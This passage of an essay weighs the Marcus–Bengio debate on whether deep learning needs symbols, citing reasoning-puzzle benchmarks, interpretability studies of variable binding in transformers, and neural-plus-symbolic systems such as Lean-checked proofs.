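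The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in his widely read essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, were closed problems, while common sense was open-ended, an argument that language models have since tested.

### Was he right about reliability?

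Marcus had tested GPT-2 by giving it short passages to complete. In one, the speaker had dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 had to fill in where the clothes were. It answered "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen instead of seven. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but they were wrong. Marcus concluded that the model had learned which words tend to occur together but kept no record of where the clothes were or how many frogs remained.

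Marcus doubted that more data would help. He wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". Google's chatbot Meena, trained on nearly ten times as much text as GPT-2, named the same band as its favorite and its least favorite.

Current models answer both the laundry question and the frog question correctly, and they handle similar questions easily, without container axioms or a hand-built module for tracking objects. Either they learned to track objects from data and practice, or they do not need to do it in the way Marcus had in mind. Both possibilities count against his claim that built-in frameworks are a prerequisite. He can fairly say that text alone was not enough, since developers also trained these models on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, but that training is also a form of learning.

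His broader complaint is harder to test. He called GPT-2's intelligence "pointillistic", meaning that it worked in many cases and failed unpredictably in others that looked much the same. A model can pass his published examples and still fail unpredictably on similar ones, particularly if its training data included the published examples. Puzzles that researchers can make gradually harder are a better test.

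*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used four kinds of such puzzles and raised the difficulty by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers to ferry across a river. It compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and reasoning only delayed the collapse. This failure looks like that of the system that could add six 1s but not seven, because a program that solves one of these puzzles by a general rule keeps working when a disk is added.

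*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had mistaken limits on how much a model can write for limits on its reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The rule for choosing each move stays simple, but a model that has to write out every move can run out of room. The reply also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. One author credited Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, but readers can check both objections for themselves.

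The collapse in the Apple results still fits Marcus's view that symbol manipulation is the more dependable way to carry out a long procedure. A person with pencil and paper would probably also slip somewhere in 32,767 moves, while a conventional program would not. But the collapse is poor evidence that the models could not understand the procedure. A model that writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi and runs it can solve 15 disks as easily as five, although ordinary symbolic software then carries out the moves.

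## Where they parted: the meaning of "deep learning" and the need for symbols

Bengio and Marcus largely agreed on what the networks of 2019 could not do. In the week after their debate, they disagreed on what to call a system that could do it, and on whether such a system would contain symbols. A similar disagreement can arise when a language model writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi and runs it, since one observer can credit deep learning and another can credit symbols.

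### What counts as deep learning

Marcus called his first post after the debate "The Deep Learning Pivot". He argued that the field had changed the meaning of "deep learning" to absorb its critics' ideas. Bengio replied by defining deep learning as an open research program. That definition made his new work on causes and modules as much a part of deep learning as convolution. Marcus objected that a research program is not a set of techniques.

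Whether "deep learning is not enough" is true depends on how deep learning is defined. Suppose someone adds a memory with named slots to a network, and the network then copies odd binary numbers correctly after training only on even ones. If deep learning means the statistical technique that Marcus described in 2018, it was not enough, because the network needed the added memory. Someone who defines deep learning as a research program would count the same memory as one of its results.

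The narrow definition makes Marcus's claim easy to test, but Bengio hardly disputed that version of it, since he had already said that bigger versions of existing networks would not be enough. If deep learning is instead defined broadly enough to include every successful addition to a neural network, no experiment can show that it has failed.

The loosest definition of deep learning is the one Marcus attributed to Bengio, that its only commitment was to be neurologically based. Marcus cited it in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020), where he debated Danny Lange, head of AI at the software company Unity. Lange said that deep learning was "not a replication of the human brain" and compared imitating the brain to building a mechanical horse. Marcus complained that he had now heard "both opposite extremes" from deep learning's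 defenders. He had a point, but a disagreement between two people about a definition doesn't show that either of them changed it.

A research program can still be proved wrong. Bengio's was committed to representations that a network learns rather than rules that people write, and he would have been wrong if machines had learned to reason only after engineers attached a hand-written rule system. Whether machines need such a system to reason is a more useful question to argue about than whether a given method counts as "deep learning."

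Marcus also uses his favorite term, "hybrid", broadly. He counts Google Search as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. In his 2022 essay for Noema, he extended the word to networks that learn to manipulate symbols by themselves, because "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He argued that how a system works now is a separate question from how it came to work that way. This is reasonable, but it means that the same trained network can be pure deep learning by Bengio's definition and a hybrid by Marcus's.

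The computer scientist Ashok Goel, then editor of AI Magazine, had seen the same kind of argument in the 1980s. One camp says that a network that recognizes images contains no prior knowledge, while the other sees plenty in the network's design and the choice of features. Goel thought that such arguments produced "much heat but little insight".

By February 2020, Marcus was describing Bengio's causal and modular methods as "significantly broadening the toolkit of deep learning", which was close to Bengio's own view. (D'Avila Garcez and Lamb quote nearly the same passage as part of the debate, but it comes from Marcus's paper.) Marcus still doubted that the broader toolkit would suffice without symbols.

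### A bet, and a test for it

In a passage Marcus quotes from the written exchange after the debate, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning would achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people may perform, but "using a substrate very different from GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, or classical symbolic AI). The result would learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the inefficient searches of classical AI. It would also have human limits, such as managing only a few levels of recursion, while a conventional program can handle far more. Most people understand "the cat the dog chased escaped", for example, but get lost in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped".

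Marcus answered that nobody can tell from the outside whether a network is an alternative to symbol manipulation or an example of it. He proposed looking inside a working network to see whether its parts map onto variables, bindings and operations. He would count the network as a victory for both symbol manipulation and neural networks if they do, whatever its designers intended, and as a defeat for symbol manipulation if none do. His "own strong bet" was that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them.

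Bengio and Marcus could both be right, because Bengio's claim was mainly about the physical machinery of a system and Marcus's was about the procedure it follows. The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction. An abacus and a pocket calculator, for example, can follow the same procedure for addition with entirely different parts. A network that binds variables using long lists of continuous numbers would fit both claims. Only Bengio would be right if a network reasoned well and nothing in it resembled a variable. Only Marcus would be right if systems reasoned reliably only after engineers added a separate symbolic component.

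Marcus did not say how close a match the test requires, and a network might bind variables imperfectly or only sometimes.

There is also some doubt about what Bengio said in the debate. In 2020 Marcus reported that Bengio had talked about techniques for passing variables by name. Passing a variable by name means giving a procedure the variable's name, to look up when needed, instead of its current value. In 2022 Marcus wrote in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". These two accounts conflict, because passing variables by name is symbol manipulation by Marcus's own definition.

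They are consistent if Bengio was rejecting a separate component built in the classical way, while accepting that a network must somehow perform the function of variables. This reading fits the keys in his "conscious state", which work like names, and his rejection of the word "hybrid". It also fits his remark in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* that "there are ways to get to human-like reasoning with deep learning architectures". The written bet is better evidence of his view because it is in his own words.

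### Looking for variables inside a network

In 2020, researchers had few ways to apply Marcus's test to a large network. They have since become much better at it, mainly by changing a network's internal activity while it runs and observing the effect on its answer.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to read 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last line names a letter whose value the network must give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the answer is 8. These chains were up to four steps long, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains. The network had no built-in memory for variables. The researchers trained it on 450,000 programs and ran the final test on 49,000 others.

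The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time, close to chance. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had found a shortcut, which was to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where longer chains often began. Much later, accuracy rose again, eventually passing 99.9%.

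To see what had changed, Wu and colleagues copied each program, changing the digit at the start of the chain. They ran the network on the copy, recorded its internal activity at one place, and inserted that activity into its run on the original program. If the answer switched to the new digit, that place was carrying the value. In general, the value moved along the chain, from the line with b to the line with q and on to z. A few attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between positions, handled each step.

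This closely resembles looking up variables in a computer's memory, but when the answer was on the first line, the network often still used its old shortcut and sent the number straight to the end. In four-step programs, the researchers could not trace the value past the second step. Because the same generator produced the training and test programs, the 99.9% does not show that the network could follow a chain of ten steps, which a conventional program could do.

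A network trained only to bind variables might be expected to learn to do so, but results from Llama3-70B, a general language model from Meta, are harder to reconcile with the view that networks do without variables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used arbitrary words to test the model on the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. After two complete examples and the first two words of a third, Llama supplied the right last word 95% of the time.

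The researchers found three groups of attention heads that worked in sequence:

- Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark each word's role, A or B.
- Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- Heads in the late layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, and output it.

One experiment separated a word's role from the word itself. "Cat dog cat" follows the pattern ABA and "dog cat cat" follows ABB, so the final "cat" is A in the first and B in the second. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of the early heads at that last word from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, Llama's preference shifted toward the ABB answer. The word was the same in both prompts, so the copied activity must have carried its role. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly drove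 the probability of the right answer toward zero. In a control test, almost all of the less relevant heads had to be switched off to produce the same effect. The causal tests used small sets of 20 prompts, but the different kinds of evidence agree.

The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activity that marked them also carried some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. People have the same weakness, so it is the sort of human limitation that Bengio's bet predicted.

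### How vectors can hold variables

There is a way to write bindings as lists of numbers, or vectors, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Give each variable a vector r and each value a vector v. To bind a value to a variable, multiply every number in v by every number in r, which produces a table. The tables for several bindings can be added together. If x is bound to one value and y to another, the sum is:

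M = vₓrₓᵀ + vᵧrᵧᵀ

Multiplying M by the vector for x looks up the value of x:

Mrₓ = vₓ(rₓ · rₓ) + vᵧ(rᵧ · rₓ)

The dot product in each bracket measures how much two variable vectors overlap. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is exactly the value of x. If the vectors overlap slightly, so that the second bracket is 0.1, the result is the value of x plus a tenth of the value of y. The binding is then no longer exact, but the network can usually still recover the right value.

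*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding linearly transformed versions of such representations in a wide range of models that nobody had designed to have them. It rejects the view that networks let science do without symbols. It also rejects the view that successful networks simply implement a symbol system, because the match is only approximate. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had wanted operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based handling of symbols, but in these models the vector operations seem to be an approximate way of handling symbols.

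### Who can claim the result

Marcus can say that researchers found variables and bindings inside working networks, as he had predicted, and by his test that is a victory for symbol manipulation. Bengio can say that his own prediction also held, because the networks learned this machinery from data, on a substrate unlike that of classical AI.

The results go against Marcus on a different point. In Noema he had sorted systems into those that come with symbol manipulation, those that can learn it and those that cannot learn all of it, and had placed current deep learning, with some caveats, in the last group. He had never said that learning it was impossible, but in 2001 he had called it unlikely. He therefore advised researchers to consider building the machinery in, which these tasks did not require.

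One possible defense is that the transformer's design already included symbolic machinery, though not explicitly. Attention compares items, and it separates the keys used to find information from the information itself, which resembles looking up a variable by name. Yang and colleagues left open how much this mattered. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested it by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and removing these features one at a time.

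Their main measure was a "flip rate". They averaged the network's internal activity over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the activity on a new ABA prompt, or subtracted it on an ABB prompt, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. An ordinary transformer and two of the altered transformers flipped 100% of the time, and a third altered transformer flipped about 90% of the time. A plain multilayer network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, but needed about twice as many training steps.

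The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was near zero with 200 different training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it rose from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten.

Another of their tests resembles Marcus's even-number example. During training, some words appeared only in the A role and others only in the B role, and the test swapped them. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when every word had been tied to one role. With 10,000 words, even the plain multilayer network made no errors. Marcus had used networks of this kind to show that training does not carry over to items in unfamiliar positions.

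This is strong evidence that a network does not need attention to overcome this problem, but weaker evidence that the plain network has variables. A high flip rate shows that the network represents which rule applies, and that this representation controls its answer. Li and Webb say it is still unknown how the plain network implements the mechanism, so Marcus's mapping has not been done for that network. The small transformers learned only the first of Llama's three stages in the same form. The architecture comparison used five million training prompts, so it does not address Marcus's complaint that networks need far more experience than people do.

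### When the symbols are outside the network

Language models now also use symbolic software directly, by writing and running programs or by calling a calculator. Marcus argued in 2025 and 2026 that this vindicates hybrid systems. The combined system fits his definition of a hybrid, since it uses both neural networks and symbols. It also fits the view of d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who wrote in 2020 that the argument over neurons and symbols should become a question of how to compute with symbols "inside or outside of a neural network". They pointed out that once a network has learned to add, people will probably want the addition to be exact and to work for any number, which ordinary symbolic computation does easily.

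In mathematical proof, the contributions of neural networks and symbol manipulation are easy to tell apart. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs, the network produces the argument. Lean then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which is pure symbol manipulation.

Claude found the argument with Alpöge's guidance. Lean checked that each step followed by fixed rules, which is pure symbol manipulation. Lean had been available for more than a decade and had not produced a proof by itself. But hardly anyone could have had good reason to believe Claude's argument without Lean's check, which supplied the reliability that Marcus had always said came from symbols.

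The best reply is that this is a much weaker kind of hybrid than the one Marcus recommended. In 2020 he wanted machines with symbolic machinery, partly innate frameworks of knowledge and explicit models of the world at their core. Lean is a general tool that mathematicians already used, and using it does not give a mathematician a different kind of mind.

Marcus's own reasoning about people strengthens this reply. He argued that because people can learn formal logic and can write and debug programs, the brain's neurons must be able to manipulate symbols. By the same reasoning, a network that can write a correct formal proof must be able to manipulate symbols too, even before a checker verifies the proof. This supports his claim that symbols are necessary, but not his claim that engineers have to supply them.

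Asking what a system loses without its symbolic part is more informative than asking whether it counts as a hybrid. AlphaGo played worse without its tree search, so the search was part of its skill. A language model loses accuracy on longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles when it cannot run a program to solve them. A system that writes formal proofs would mainly lose certainty that they are correct if its proof checker were removed, although the checker can also help during the search, because a rejected step shows where the model should try again.
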